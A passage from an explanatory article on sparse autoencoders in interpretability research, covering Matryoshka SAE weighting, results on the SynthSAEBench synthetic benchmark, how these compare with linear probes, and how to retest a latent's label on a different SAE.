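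For Gemma 2 2B, the researchers used five groups, from 128 to 32,768 latents, and multiplied the weight by a constant at each step from the largest group to the smallest. A constant of about 0.75, which gives the smallest group a weight of 0.32, did better on several measures than an ordinary SAE or a standard Matryoshka SAE, and still kept absorption low. Results on one measure were better with more weight on the small groups, and the researchers couldn't explain why. They also show that a single weight can't always cancel both errors for every concept, so some latents will still hedge and others absorb.

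### SAEs tested against known features

*SynthSAEBench* has 16,384 known features in 768 dimensions, so researchers can use it to compare types of SAE without depending on a label or a judge. For each sample, it selects which features are present, gives each a strength, and adds up their directions, weighted by strength. Each feature is present in between 0.05% and 40% of samples, and a sample contains 34 features on average. Many features are correlated, and the benchmark also has hierarchies in which related specific features never occur together, just as a single animal can't be both a dog and a bird.

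The benchmark matches each latent to the feature closest to its decoder direction and counts the latent's errors exactly. The SAEs have 4,096 latents, a quarter of the number of features, to imitate SAEs for real models, which also have fewer latents than features.

Between L0s of 15 and 45, a higher L0 again raised sensitivity and lowered specificity. The types of SAE differed as follows:

| Type of SAE | Detection of the true features | Reconstruction |
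|---|---|---|
| Matryoshka | Best, with F1 peaking at about 0.88 | Poor |
| BatchTopK and JumpReLU | In between, and close to each other | In between |
| Matching Pursuit | Poor | Best |

Matching Pursuit SAEs choose their latents one at a time, each to fit what the previous ones left over. Packing the features into fewer dimensions, so that their directions overlapped more, made these SAEs reconstruct the activations better but detect the features worse, because they were fitting the accidental overlaps. Together with the errors of 2.73 and 4.88 in *Sparse but Wrong*, this is strong evidence that latents need to be tested even when reconstruction is good.

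If a latent with an F1 of 0.88 has equal specificity and sensitivity, it misses about one in eight instances of its feature, and about one in eight of its firings is a false alarm. Logistic regression probes on the same data reached an average F1 of 0.974. The comparison favours the probes, which learned from labelled examples, had a threshold tuned for each feature, and covered only the 4,096 most frequent features. The latents were learned without labels and used a fixed threshold of zero. Still, the probes show that the data contained the information needed to detect these features, so the latents' low scores come from how SAEs represent that information.

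Matryoshka SAEs still detected features best when the researchers varied the strength of correlations, the frequency of features and the depth of hierarchies. Greater variation in the strength of each feature lowered F1 for every type of SAE, because weak instances became hard to distinguish from overlap with other features. The same difficulty may cause many of the weak false alarms and misses in real latents.

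Synthetic data can't settle how large these effects are in a language model. Nobody knows how many features a real model has, how strongly they correlate or how deep their hierarchies go, and some concepts may not correspond to a single direction. *SynthSAEBench* calls itself a lower-bound test because an SAE that fails on ideal data is unlikely to succeed on real data. That is reasonable for the general problem, but the benchmark's correlations and hierarchies could be harder to handle than those in a real model, so real SAEs could score above 0.88. The benchmark also doesn't test the wording of labels. It picks the best-matching feature afterwards, whereas a person has to commit to a label such as "neuroscience" and may choose one that fits no single feature.

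### Retesting a label on another SAE

A tester can reuse much of the work from one label test on a second SAE. Whether a passage is in French doesn't depend on the SAE, so the tester can measure sensitivity by running the new SAE on the same labelled sample of French text and counting the misses. To measure specificity, the tester has to label new passages, because the new latent fires in different places.

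The tester also has to find the corresponding latent. A similar decoder direction helps identify it, but two latents can share a decoder direction and still have different gaps, because absorption mainly changes the encoder of the general latent. It is safer to choose the latent that best detects the concept on part of the labelled text and keep the rest for the test.

When several SAEs are available for a layer, the same sample can help choose between them. Karvonen and colleagues suggest an L0 of 50 to 150 as a compromise across their measures, which is a sensible place to start. For a monitor, a higher L0 may also be worth trying, because raising the threshold later can remove weak false alarms but can't recover misses. For a study of one narrow behaviour, a sparser SAE with a more specific latent may be the better choice, provided the label is narrowed to match.
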